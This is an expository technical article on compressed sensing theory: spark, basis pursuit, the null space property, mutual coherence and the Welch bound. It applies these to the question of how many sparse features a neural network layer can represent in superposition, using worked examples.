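# Compressed sensing and superposition: sparse recovery guarantees, phase transitions and what they say about neural representations

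## Sparse features stored in fewer dimensions: the recovery problem

Compressed sensing is a branch of applied mathematics that studies how to recover a vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries, when most of those entries are zero. It took its present form around 2006, in papers by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho, and one of its best-known uses is shortening magnetic resonance scans. The same equations arise in research on neural networks. A layer of a network represents its input as a list of numbers, called activations, and many researchers suspect that a few thousand activations carry information about far more properties of the input than there are activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, called this arrangement superposition, demonstrated it in small trained networks, and noted its close connection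 to compressed sensing.

The connection to compressed sensing is attractive because its theorems relate the number of measurements to the number of nonzero entries one can recover. Writers on neural networks often cite these theorems as limits on what a layer can hold. Whether they are such limits depends on each theorem's conditions, so the problem needs an exact statement.

### The model h = Wx

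A feature is a property of the input whose value the layer carries, for instance whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Let n be the number of features and collect their values for one input in a vector x of length n. The layer has m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and its activation vector h is

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

Here W, the dictionary, is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Its columns w₁, …, wₙ are the feature directions, and feature i adds wᵢ to the activations when its value is 1. The support of x is the set of positions where x is nonzero, which are the active features, and x is k-sparse if its support has at most k members. If each feature is active with probability p, called the density, then k is about pn.

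In this model, only the step from features to activations is linear. Elhage and colleagues note that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. The vector x is also a theoretical assumption in a trained language model, since no component of the network stores it as a list. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real activations have this form. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state it as an approximation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, allowing for a residual that no feature direction explains.

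### Why sparsity can single out one answer

Recovering x from h means solving m equations in n unknowns. When m < n, there is never exactly one solution. The null space of W, which is the set of vectors z with Wz = 0, has at least n − m dimensions, so it contains nonzero vectors. If x solves the equations, so does x + tz for any such z and every number t.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with colour. Three features, the amounts of red, green and blue, are represented in a plane. Red points along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120° apart and sum to zero. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) maps to the same point, because it adds 2/3 of each primary to the dark red, and equal amounts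 of all three cancel. No decoder can tell from the point alone which of the two colours produced it.

Now suppose that a colour contains at most two of the primaries, in amounts that are never negative. Two colours on the same point must differ by the same amount t in all three primaries. But the smallest amount in each colour is zero, so t must be zero. Therefore no two of these colours share a point. The restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three primaries.

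Recovery in this example depended on the amounts being non-negative as well as on sparsity. If negative amounts were possible, a mixture of −1/3 green and −1/3 blue would also land on (1/3, 0), and only colours made from a single primary could be recovered reliably. The classical count of measurements doesn't assume that the signs are known.

### Exhaustive search and the 2k minimum

The most direct decoder tries supports in order of size, starting with the empty set, then single features, pairs, triples and so on. For each support, it keeps only the corresponding columns of W and tries to solve the m equations for the values on that support. It stops at the first support for which all the equations hold, so it returns a sparsest vector consistent with h.

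This search returns the true x for every k-sparse x exactly when every 2k columns of W are linearly independent, meaning that a combination of them equals zero only if all its coefficients are zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) gives the proof. Suppose that two different k-sparse vectors x and x′ produce the same activations. Then W(x − x′) = 0, and x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some 2k columns are dependent. Therefore, if every 2k columns are independent, x is the only k-sparse vector consistent with h, and the search must return it.

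For the other direction, suppose that some 2k columns of W are linearly dependent. Then there is a nonzero z with at most 2k nonzero entries and Wz = 0. Split those entries into two groups of at most k each. Let x consist of the first group, and let x′ consist of the second group with its signs reversed. Then z = x − x′, so Wx = Wx′, and two different k-sparse vectors share one activation vector. Any decoder, including the search, can return only one of them, so no method can recover all k-sparse vectors unless every set of 2k columns is linearly independent.

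At most m columns of length m can be linearly independent, so the condition requires m ≥ 2k, regardless of the number of features n. In exact arithmetic, four dimensions are enough for a million features of which at most two are active. The smallest number of linearly dependent columns is called the spark of W. The condition is equivalent to the spark exceeding 2k, and the spark is at most m + 1.

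Recovery from only 2k measurements relies on exact arithmetic, however, which is a strong assumption. *Vandermonde* matrices, in which each column lists the successive powers of one number, reach this minimum, but *Bit Precision Analysis for Compressed Sensing* (2009) points out that the precision they need grows without bound as n grows. Independence only ensures that no nontrivial combination of the columns is exactly zero. A combination of 2k independent columns, with coefficients of ordinary size, can still have a length of one trillionth, and then a tiny change in h changes the answer completely. Activations have limited precision and some noise, so 2k is best read as a lower bound on the number of dimensions, which a working layer is unlikely to reach.

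Trying every possible support is also impractical. For 50 nonzero entries among 100, *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) counts about 10²⁹ supports. With 65,536 features, there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose ten. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was fast for every matrix would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing the spark is also NP-hard. Their proof turns the search for a group of mutually connected points in a graph into a search for a small set of linearly dependent columns. There is therefore no known efficient way, in general, even to check whether a given W meets the 2k condition.

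Hardness of this kind concerns the worst matrices. For favourable ones a tractable method, basis pursuit, replaces the search.

### From measurements to activations

The vocabulary of compressed sensing carries over to a neural layer term by term.

| Symbol | In compressed sensing | In a neural layer |
|---|---|---|
| x | sparse signal | feature values |
| h | measurements | activations |
| W | measurement matrix | dictionary of feature directions |
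| n | length of the signal | number of features |
| m | number of measurements | number of dimensions |
| k | number of nonzero entries | number of active features |

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. When a layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. This requirement is sensible because a space can hold more than m directions without the features being recoverable. Their definition is about directions rather than neurons. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45° from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost.

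Interference is the error that overlap causes in a readout. Take columns of unit length and read feature i by the inner product of h with the feature's own direction:

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ.

The sum on the right is the interference from the other active features. In the colour example each pair of directions has inner product −1/2, so the dark red at 1/3 produces a false reading of −1/6 for both green and blue. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats the more general case in which the readout for feature i uses some other vector bᵢ. The interference from feature j then depends on ⟨bᵢ, wⱼ⟩, and so on the decoder as well as the layer. Interference can occur without any loss of information. With at most two primaries, the point in the plane determines the colour completely, although the inner products give false values.

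These works use different notation, so a formula copied from one to another can change meaning. Elhage and colleagues write n for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions, as above. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write n and d, respectively. Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features, while Garg and colleagues use d for the number of dimensions and m for the number of features.

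### What the analogy assumes

Applying a recovery theorem to a neural layer requires three assumptions, any of which may fail while the others hold. The first is that the matrix W meets the theorem's conditions. An engineer building a sensor can choose W to meet them, often by drawing it at random. A network learns W by training to reduce error on a task, which may or may not produce a suitable matrix.

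The second assumption in the basic theorems is that the signal has at most k nonzero entries, which can be anywhere in the vector. In real text, some features tend to occur together. For example, a passage in French is more likely than most to mention Paris. A theorem that holds for every support still covers such features, though it may require more dimensions than they need, but a theorem about independently drawn supports may not apply. Real features may also be weakly active where the theorems require an exact zero.

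Finally, the theorems place no limit on how long the decoder can compute. How realistic this is depends on who or what does the decoding, and for a neural layer there are three candidates.

The next layer has the least freedom because it applies only one linear map, usually followed by a bias and a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues expect linear representations partly because a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that are conflated in this argument. Linear representation means that h = Wx, while linear accessibility means that an inner product with a fixed vector recovers each feature to within a given error. They prove that linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear representation as more features become active together.

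Several later layers in sequence can do more, because each can correct the previous layer's result. But the number of layers is fixed, and they also have to perform the rest of the network's computation.

An outside analyst who records the activations can run any published recovery algorithm, however much computation it needs, but does not know the matrix W. The standard theorems assume that this matrix is known, whereas someone studying a trained network has to estimate the feature directions from the activations. This is commonly done with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few learned directions at a time. Shi and colleagues treat recovering values through a known dictionary and identifying an unknown dictionary as separate problems, and solving the first does not solve the second.

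They also point out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately, so a proof that recovery is impossible does not automatically limit what the network can do.

### Guarantees for every input and guarantees for most

Recovery theorems also differ in which vectors they cover. A uniform guarantee states that one fixed W works for every k-sparse vector at once. A typical-case guarantee states that recovery succeeds with high probability for a given support or for one drawn at random. A small example separates them. Let m = 3 and n = 4, with feature directions

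w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0, 1, 0), w₃ = (0, 0, 1), w₄ = (1, 1, 1).

Any three of these columns are independent, but all four together are dependent. Because every pair is independent, the search recovers every vector with one active feature, which is a uniform guarantee for k = 1. A uniform guarantee for k = 2 would require all four columns to be independent, which is impossible in three dimensions. For example, setting features 1 and 2 to 1 gives h = (1, 1, 0), but so does setting feature 4 to 1 and feature 3 to −1, since w₄ − w₃ = (1, 1, 0).

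Yet this failure is exceptional. If features 1 and 2 have nonzero values a and b, another pair of columns can produce (a, b, 0) only when a = b. If the two values are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the search therefore succeeds with probability one, which is a typical-case guarantee for k = 2 on that support. More generally, if every m columns are linearly independent, two different sets of k < m columns span different k-dimensional subspaces, whose intersection has lower dimension. Hence, as *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ₁ Tail Minimization* (2016) proves, almost every vector on a given support is still the unique sparsest solution even when k is too large for this to hold for every vector. The bound m ≥ 2k is therefore necessary only for uniform recovery.

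A guarantee for "almost every" vector depends on the assumed distribution. For example, two features will often have equal values if features are simply on or off. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study this on-or-off case, where the only randomness is in the support, the set of active features. In one of their models, each feature is active independently with probability p. In the other, the support can be any set of at most k features, including the least favourable. Whether a typical-case or worst-case guarantee suits a neural network depends on the use. Training minimises an average error, and a network can do well on average while misreading a few rare combinations of features. A typical-case guarantee therefore gives little assurance to someone who relies on a readout to catch those combinations.

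### An example layer

The theorems are stated in different forms, many with unspecified constants, so they are easier to compare on an example layer of fixed size. The layer has m = 4,096 dimensions and n = 65,536 features, which is sixteen features per dimension, or an undersampling ratio m/n of 1/16. If 64 features are active on an average input, the density p is about 0.1 per cent. These figures are powers of two and don't describe a particular model, since there is no agreed count of the features in a real network. The number of active features k is not fixed, and the recovery conditions differ in how large it can be.

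## Basis pursuit: finding the sparse vector by minimising a sum of magnitudes

Exhaustive search looks for the vector with the fewest nonzero entries among all those consistent with the activations h. Basis pursuit keeps the constraint but, instead of counting the nonzero entries, adds up their magnitudes:

minimise ‖y‖₁ = |y₁| + … + |yₙ| subject to Wy = h.

The sum ‖y‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of y. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001, reprinted from 1998) proposed minimising it to describe a fully known signal with a few waveforms from a large collection. Candès, Romberg and Tao, and Donoho in *Compressed Sensing*, later applied the same minimisation to signals known only through a few measurements. They proved that it can recover a sparse signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries when the measurements are suitably random. Garg and colleagues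 use these results as the benchmark for nonlinear decoding of linearly stored features.

### A linear program

Minimising magnitudes is tractable because it amounts to a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The absolute values are not linear, but a standard substitution, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe, removes them. Write each entry as a difference of two nonnegative numbers, yᵢ = yᵢ⁺ − yᵢ⁻, and

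minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ⁺ + yᵢ⁻) subject to W(y⁺ − y⁻) = h, y⁺ ≥ 0, y⁻ ≥ 0.

At the minimum, at least one of yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ is zero for each i. If both were positive, subtracting the smaller from each would leave their difference unchanged and lower the total. The total therefore equals ‖y‖₁, and the two problems have the same solutions. Unlike the search over supports, a linear program can be solved in time polynomial in its size.

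For the example layer, the program has 131,072 nonnegative unknowns and 4,096 equations. Chen and colleagues already worked at this scale in the 1990s, with a program of 212,992 unknowns and 8,192 equations, but they used only collections of waveforms that allow a shortcut for multiplying by W. A learned dictionary has no such shortcut, so one multiplication by W takes about 268 million elementary multiplications. A solver needs many such steps in succession, which an analyst's computer can do easily, but a single network layer performs only one.

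### Why magnitudes favour sparse solutions and squares do not

The equation y₁ + 2y₂ = 2 has two unknowns, and its solutions form a line in the plane. The solution with the smallest sum of magnitudes is (0, 1), which has one nonzero entry. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), which has two nonzero entries.

The points with |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ r fill a diamond with its corners on the axes. As r grows from zero, the diamond first touches the line at the corner (0, 1), when r = 1. The points with y₁² + y₂² ≤ r² fill a disc instead, and a growing disc first touches the line where the radius is perpendicular to it, which need not be on an axis. Bandeira and colleagues attribute the success of the ℓ1 norm to the diamond's pointedness, which increases with the dimension. With n unknowns, the diamond becomes a solid with 2n corners, one in each direction along each axis, and the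 points on its edges and other low-dimensional faces have few nonzero entries.

Replacing one entry of 1 with two entries of 1/2 halves the sum of squares but leaves the sum of magnitudes at 1. Minimising squares therefore tends to spread a value over many entries, even when this makes the sum of magnitudes somewhat larger. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on a test signal made of a single waveform from their dictionary, for which the least-squares solution used many waveforms.

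If the rows of W are linearly independent, the least-squares solution is Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹h. This is a fixed linear function of h, so a linear readout of the activations can compute it. No fixed matrix computes the basis pursuit solution, because the features it sets to zero depend on the input.

### The noisy version

Requiring Wy = h exactly makes little sense when h contains noise or a component that no feature explains. The usual remedy is to penalise the mismatch rather than forbid it:

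minimise ½‖h − Wy‖₂² + λ‖y‖₁,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length and λ > 0 sets the price of large entries against that of a poor fit. Signal-processing researchers know this problem as basis pursuit denoising, and statisticians know it as the LASSO.

The penalty biases the estimate even when there is no noise. Suppose the feature directions have unit length, no two are parallel, and a single feature is active with value a > 0. If a > λ, the LASSO returns a − λ for that feature and zero for all others. If a is at most λ, it returns zero everywhere. A larger λ suppresses more false readings, but it also shrinks the remaining values further and misses more weak features.

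### The null space property

In the noiseless problem, the other vectors that satisfy the constraint have the form x + z, where x is the true vector and z is a nonzero vector in the null space of W. Basis pursuit recovers x if every such z increases the sum of magnitudes. Off the support of x, each nonzero entry of z adds its full magnitude to the sum. On the support, an entry of z may cancel part of the corresponding entry of x, reducing the sum by at most its own magnitude.

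The matrix W has the null space property of order k if, for every nonzero z with Wz = 0 and every set S of at most k positions,

Σ_{i∈S} |zᵢ| < Σ_{i∉S} |zᵢ|.

Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if the k largest entries of each nonzero null vector of W make up less than half of that vector's total magnitude. Lu gives this theorem, which has a short proof.

To show that the property is sufficient, let x be k-sparse with support S, and let x + z be any other vector consistent with h. Then

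‖x + z‖₁ = Σ_{i∈S} |xᵢ + zᵢ| + Σ_{i∉S} |zᵢ|
≥ Σ_{i∈S} |xᵢ| − Σ_{i∈S} |zᵢ| + Σ_{i∉S} |zᵢ|
> ‖x‖₁.

The second line uses |xᵢ + zᵢ| ≥ |xᵢ| − |zᵢ|, and the third uses the null space property. Every other vector that fits the measurements therefore has a larger sum, so basis pursuit returns x.

To prove necessity, suppose that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector. Take any nonzero z in the null space and any set S of at most k positions. Let x equal z on S and zero elsewhere, and let x′ equal −z off S and zero on S. Then x − x′ = z, so x and x′ are different vectors with the same activations. Since x is k-sparse, basis pursuit must return it, which requires ‖x‖₁ < ‖x′‖₁. This is the inequality in the definition.

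The property is stronger than the earlier requirement that every 2k columns be linearly independent. If some 2k columns were dependent, a null vector would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the k largest of them would carry at least half of its magnitude. The converse fails. Consider the directions

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (1/3, 1/3).

Any two of the three columns are linearly independent, so exhaustive search recovers any single active feature. But setting feature 3 to 1 gives h = (1/3, 1/3), and basis pursuit returns (1/3, 1/3, 0) instead of the true vector (0, 0, 1), because its magnitudes sum to 2/3 rather than 1. The error comes from minimising the sum of magnitudes instead of the number of nonzero entries.

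The failure comes from the short third direction, which needs a large coefficient to produce a given activation. If all directions have unit length and no two are parallel, the null space property of order 1 always holds. For any nonzero z with Wz = 0, we have zᵢwᵢ = −Σ_{j≠i} zⱼwⱼ, and comparing the lengths of the two sides gives |zᵢ| < Σ_{j≠i} |zⱼ|. Equality would require parallel directions. Basis pursuit can therefore recover any single active feature exactly, however close together the directions are. But the directions in a trained network may differ in length, and the units an analyst chooses for each feature's value affect what basis pursuit returns.

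Checking the property is difficult for larger k. In the example layer, the null space has at least 61,440 dimensions, and the inequality must hold for every vector in it. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing how well a matrix satisfies the property is NP-hard in general, as is computing the spark. Researchers therefore usually rely on mutual coherence or restricted isometry, which *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) describes as sufficient but not necessary, so basis pursuit may still work when either condition fails.

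The null space property gives a uniform guarantee, but individual vectors can be recoverable without it. *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009) states that basis pursuit recovers every vector supported on a given set S if and only if the property's inequality holds for S. It credits this result to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen.

Bandeira and colleagues also give a test for a single vector x. Suppose that the active directions are linearly independent and that some vector u in the activation space satisfies

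⟨wᵢ, u⟩ = sign(xᵢ) for active features, and |⟨wⱼ, u⟩| < 1 for inactive ones.

Then x is the unique solution. The main step is that every y consistent with h satisfies ‖y‖₁ ≥ Σᵢ yᵢ⟨wᵢ, u⟩ = ⟨h, u⟩ = ‖x‖₁. The vector u, called a dual certificate, depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on their magnitudes.

### Three directions at 120 degrees

In the colour example from the previous section, the three unit directions sum to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). The null space property holds for k = 1, since 1 < 2, but fails for k = 2, since 2 > 1. All vectors consistent with the activations of x have the form x + t(1, 1, 1), so a decoder that satisfies the constraint only has to choose t.

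For x = (1, 0, 0), the sum of magnitudes is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit recovers x. For x = (1, 1, 0), the sum is 2|1 + t| + |t|, which is smallest at t = −1, so basis pursuit returns (0, 0, −1). Exhaustive search returns the same wrong vector, because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ and one active feature is fewer than two, so the error does not come from minimising magnitudes instead of a count.

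Basis pursuit subtracts the median of the three entries from each of them, because the median minimises the sum of distances. Least squares subtracts their mean, which turns (1, 0, 0) into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Basis pursuit therefore recovers exactly the vectors whose median is zero, including (1, −1, 0) and every other vector with two active features of opposite sign. The dual certificate shows why the signs matter. For (1, 1, 0), u would need inner product 1 with both w₁ and w₂, so its inner product with w₃ would be −2, which the test does not allow. For (1, −1, 0), the inner product with w₃ is zero, which the test allows.

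Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, relate such successes to the faces of a projected solid. With three features, the set ‖y‖₁ ≤ 1 is an octahedron, and W flattens it into a hexagon whose corners are, in order, w₁, −w₃, w₂, −w₁, w₃ and −w₂. Each edge of the octahedron represents a choice of two active features and their signs, and basis pursuit recovers that choice when the edge lands on the hexagon's boundary. The edge from w₁ to −w₂ is a side of the hexagon, but the edge from w₁ to w₂ crosses the interior. Six of the twelve edges become sides, so basis pursuit succeeds for half of the choices.

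Many features record the presence of a property, such as a mention of a dog, and have no natural negative values. Nonnegative basis pursuit uses this information:

minimise y₁ + … + yₙ subject to Wy = h and y ≥ 0.

For x = (1, 1, 0), the constraint now requires t ≥ 0, so the total is smallest at t = 0 and the program returns (1, 1, 0). In Donoho and Tanner's picture, a triangle with corners at e₁, e₂ and e₃, the vectors with a single entry of 1, replaces the octahedron. Its image is the triangle with corners at w₁, w₂ and w₃, and all three edges remain on the boundary. Changing only the class of permitted signals, with the same matrix and activations, therefore changes the number of features that the decoder can recover together.

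A neural layer can use a much simpler decoder, the one-step readout ReLU(WᵀWx), which sets negative inner products to zero. For (1, 0, 0) the inner products are (1, −1/2, −1/2), so the readout is exact. Shi and colleagues note that this works for any single active feature of any positive strength. For (1, 1, 0) the inner products are (0.5, 0.5, −1), so the readout is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their values. Doubling the output would correct this readout but change the first one to (2, 0, 0).

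Even the support is correct only when the weaker of the two active features is more than half as strong as the other. For (1, 0.4, 0), the inner products are (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), so the second feature is lost. Nonnegative basis pursuit returns both features exactly, whatever their relative strengths.

| True x | Least squares | Basis pursuit | Nonnegative basis pursuit | ReLU(WᵀWx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
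| (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Every entry in this table uses the same matrix W, so the number of features W can hold depends on the signals and the decoder. Neither form of basis pursuit is better on all inputs. The signed form recovers (1, −1, 0) but not (1, 1, 0). The nonnegative form recovers (1, 1, 0) because it excludes vectors with negative entries, which also means it cannot recover (1, −1, 0).

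The last row fails for a different reason. Shi and colleagues point out that (1, 1, 1) produces the same activations as an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell the two apart, just as none could tell the dark red from the salmon. To avoid this, either the layer must arrange its directions differently or the three features must never be equally active together.

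## Mutual coherence: a guarantee from pairwise overlaps

The null space property settles whether basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector, but checking it is NP-hard in general. A cruder quantity, which compares only two feature directions at a time, is much easier to compute. The mutual coherence of W is

μ = max_{i≠j} |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| / (‖wᵢ‖₂ ‖wⱼ‖₂),

the largest overlap between two different columns once both have unit length. It is 0 when all directions are perpendicular and 1 when two are parallel. For the three directions at 120° it is 1/2. The example layer has about 2.1 billion pairs of directions, and comparing them all takes about 9 × 10¹² multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

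### The guarantee and its proof

If the columns of W have unit length, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, or equivalently (2k − 1)μ < 1.

David Donoho and Xiaoming Huo first proved this for a dictionary made of two sets of m perpendicular directions. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) and *Sparse representations in unions of bases* (Gribonval and Nielsen) extended it to general dictionaries.

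The proof shows that small overlaps prevent a null vector from concentrating on a few entries. Let Wz = 0 with z nonzero. Taking the inner product of Wz with wᵢ gives

zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ zⱼ = 0.

Every overlap is at most μ in magnitude, so |zᵢ| ≤ μ(‖z‖₁ − |zᵢ|), which rearranges to

|zᵢ| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) · ‖z‖₁.

Each entry makes up at most this share of the total, so any k entries together make up at most kμ/(1 + μ) of it. When k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, this is less than half, so the null space property of order k holds.

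The guarantee can fail when the vectors do not have unit length. In the earlier example with w₃ = (1/3, 1/3), the coherence is about 0.71, so the formula allows one active feature, yet basis pursuit failed on feature 3. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, handle unequal lengths by minimising Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₂|yᵢ| instead of the plain sum of magnitudes. In that example, the weighted sum is about 0.47 for the true vector and 0.67 for its rival, so minimising it recovers the true vector.

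Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that the same condition suffices for orthogonal matching pursuit, a simpler decoder that selects features one at a time. At each step, it picks the direction whose inner product with the unexplained part of h is largest in magnitude. It then refits the values of all the features selected so far and subtracts their contribution from h.

To see why the first pick is correct, let a be the magnitude of the strongest active feature. Each of the other k − 1 active features can change that feature's inner product with h by at most μa, so the inner product has magnitude at least a − (k − 1)μa. An inactive feature's inner product with h has magnitude at most kμa. The first pick is therefore an active feature whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the same k directions, so the argument applies at every step.

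Noise roughly halves the permitted k. Suppose h contains noise of length at most ε, and the decoder minimises ‖y‖₁ over all y with ‖h − Wy‖₂ ≤ ε. *On Recovery of Sparse Signals via ℓ1 Minimization* (2008) cites a theorem of Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov that bounds the recovered vector's error by 2ε/√(1 − (4k − 1)μ) if (4k − 1)μ < 1. The bound becomes very large as k approaches the limit.

### The Welch bound and the square-root limit

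How small can μ be? For n unit directions in m dimensions, with n > m, the Welch bound states that

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

Shi and colleagues derive it from the matrix G = WᵀW, which lists all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to n. G has rank at most m, so at most m eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal n/m. That sum is therefore at least n²/m. It also equals the sum of the squared entries of G, and the diagonal contributes n. The squares of the other n(n − 1) entries, which are the overlaps, therefore sum to at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average.

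With one more direction than there are dimensions, the bound is 1/m. Directions pointing from the center of a regular simplex to its corners attain it, as three directions 120° apart do in the plane. The guarantee then covers k < (m + 1)/2. No uniform guarantee can cover a larger k, because m must be at least 2k.

Adding more directions quickly spoils this. Once n is at least 2m, the ratio (n − m)/(n − 1) exceeds 1/2, so μ is greater than 1/√(2m) and the guarantee requires

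k < (1 + √(2m))/2.

As n grows further, the ceiling falls towards (1 + √m)/2. The coherence guarantee therefore covers only on the order of √m active features, however well the directions are arranged. A layer needs about four times as many dimensions to double the k that the guarantee covers.

Special structure can improve the constant. For a dictionary made of J sets of m perpendicular directions, Tropp gives the sufficient condition k < (√2 − 1 + 1/(2(J − 1)))/μ. With J = 2 this is about 0.91/μ instead of 0.5/μ, but μ is still at least 1/√m, so the bound on k still grows no faster than √m.

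### The example layer

For m = 4,096 and n = 65,536, the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √(61,440 / (4,096 × 65,535)) = √(15 / 65,535) ≈ 0.0151.

Its reciprocal is about 66.1, so the guarantee requires k < 67.1/2 ≈ 33.5 and covers at most 33 active features, even with the best conceivable arrangement. Attaining the bound requires every pair of directions to overlap by the same amount, which is possible only for some values of m and n. Other arrangements come close. Tropp notes that in some dimensions, if complex numbers are allowed, m or even m + 1 sets of m perpendicular directions can be combined with no overlap above 1/√m. Sixteen such sets in 4,096 dimensions give 65,536 directions with μ = 1/64, for which the guarantee covers 32 active features.

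Random directions do much worse. The inner product of two independent random unit vectors is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m = 1/64. The largest of N such values is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Here there are about n²/2 pairs, and each can be extreme in either direction, so N is about n² and

μ ≈ √(2 ln n² / m) = √(4 ln n / m) = √(44.4 / 4,096) ≈ 0.104.

The guarantee then requires k < (1 + 9.6)/2 = 5.3, so it covers up to five active features. Coherence is the largest overlap over all pairs of directions. Lu instead gives √(2 ln n / m), about 0.074 here, which is roughly the largest overlap with one chosen direction. Using this smaller value would wrongly raise the limit to seven.

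| Directions in the example layer | μ | Certified k, no noise | Certified k, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the Welch bound | 0.0151 | 33 | 16 |
| Sixteen perpendicular sets | 0.0156 | 32 | 16 |
| Random | 0.104 | 5 | 2 |
| Any arrangement whose largest overlap is 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

None of these covers the layer's average input, which has 64 active features. Certifying k = 64 requires μ < 1/127. With 65,536 features, the Welch bound permits this only if the layer has at least 12,944 dimensions. Random directions would need about 715,000 dimensions, far more than the 65,536 that are enough to give every feature its own perpendicular direction.

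The typical overlap in the random dictionary is about 1/64, almost the same as the Welch value. Its certificate is so much lower because a few unusually close pairs, among two billion, determine μ. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" for this reason. If a network represented two related features along directions with an overlap of 0.5, the certificate for the entire layer would drop to one active feature. The overlaps in trained matrices have to be measured.

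Tropp's remedy is cumulative coherence, μ₁(k), the largest sum of absolute overlaps between one direction and any k others. Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every k-sparse vector if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. His example is an infinite sequence of directions in which the i-th and j-th overlap by (1/5)^|i−j|. The coherence is 1/5, which guarantees recovery for only two active features. But the overlaps of any direction with all the others sum to at most 1/2, so the cumulative condition holds for every finite k. Cumulative coherence helps when each direction has only a few close neighbours. When all overlaps equal μ, as they do at the Welch bound, μ₁(k) is kμ and the guarantee stays at 33 active features.

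### Nearly orthogonal, distinguishable, readable

Discussions of superposition often begin with the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. In m dimensions, up to about exp(mε²/4) directions can be chosen at random with all pairwise overlaps below ε. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.2, this gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ directions. But this result only bounds overlaps between pairs, and an input usually activates more than one feature. At μ = 0.2, the coherence guarantee covers at most two active features at a time.

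Sums of nearly orthogonal directions can coincide. Eleven unit vectors that point to the corners of a regular simplex in a ten-dimensional subspace of the example layer have pairwise inner products of −1/10 and sum to zero. If they replace eleven columns of the random dictionary, its coherence stays at about 0.10. But because they sum to zero, setting six of these features to 1 produces the same activations as setting the other five to −1, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs, even though the layer has 4,096 dimensions and no two directions are close. If feature values are never negative, these eleven directions cause a collision only when all eleven are active, as with the three directions at 120°.

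An overlap of exactly 1/10 guarantees recovery of five active features, and this example fails at six. So μ alone cannot give a better uniform guarantee. Tropp makes the same point with m + 1 equally spaced directions in m dimensions.

A decoder may fail to recover sparse inputs even when no two of them share an activation vector. In the original random dictionary, basis pursuit recovers any five active features exactly. If features are read by inner products instead, and five are active at value 1, the coherence bound guarantees only that an inactive feature reads no higher than 5 × 0.104 = 0.52. Garg and colleagues show that overlaps below ε/k keep the error of such a linear readout below ε when k features are active with values of at most 1 in magnitude. For five features and an error below 0.1, this condition requires overlaps below 0.02.

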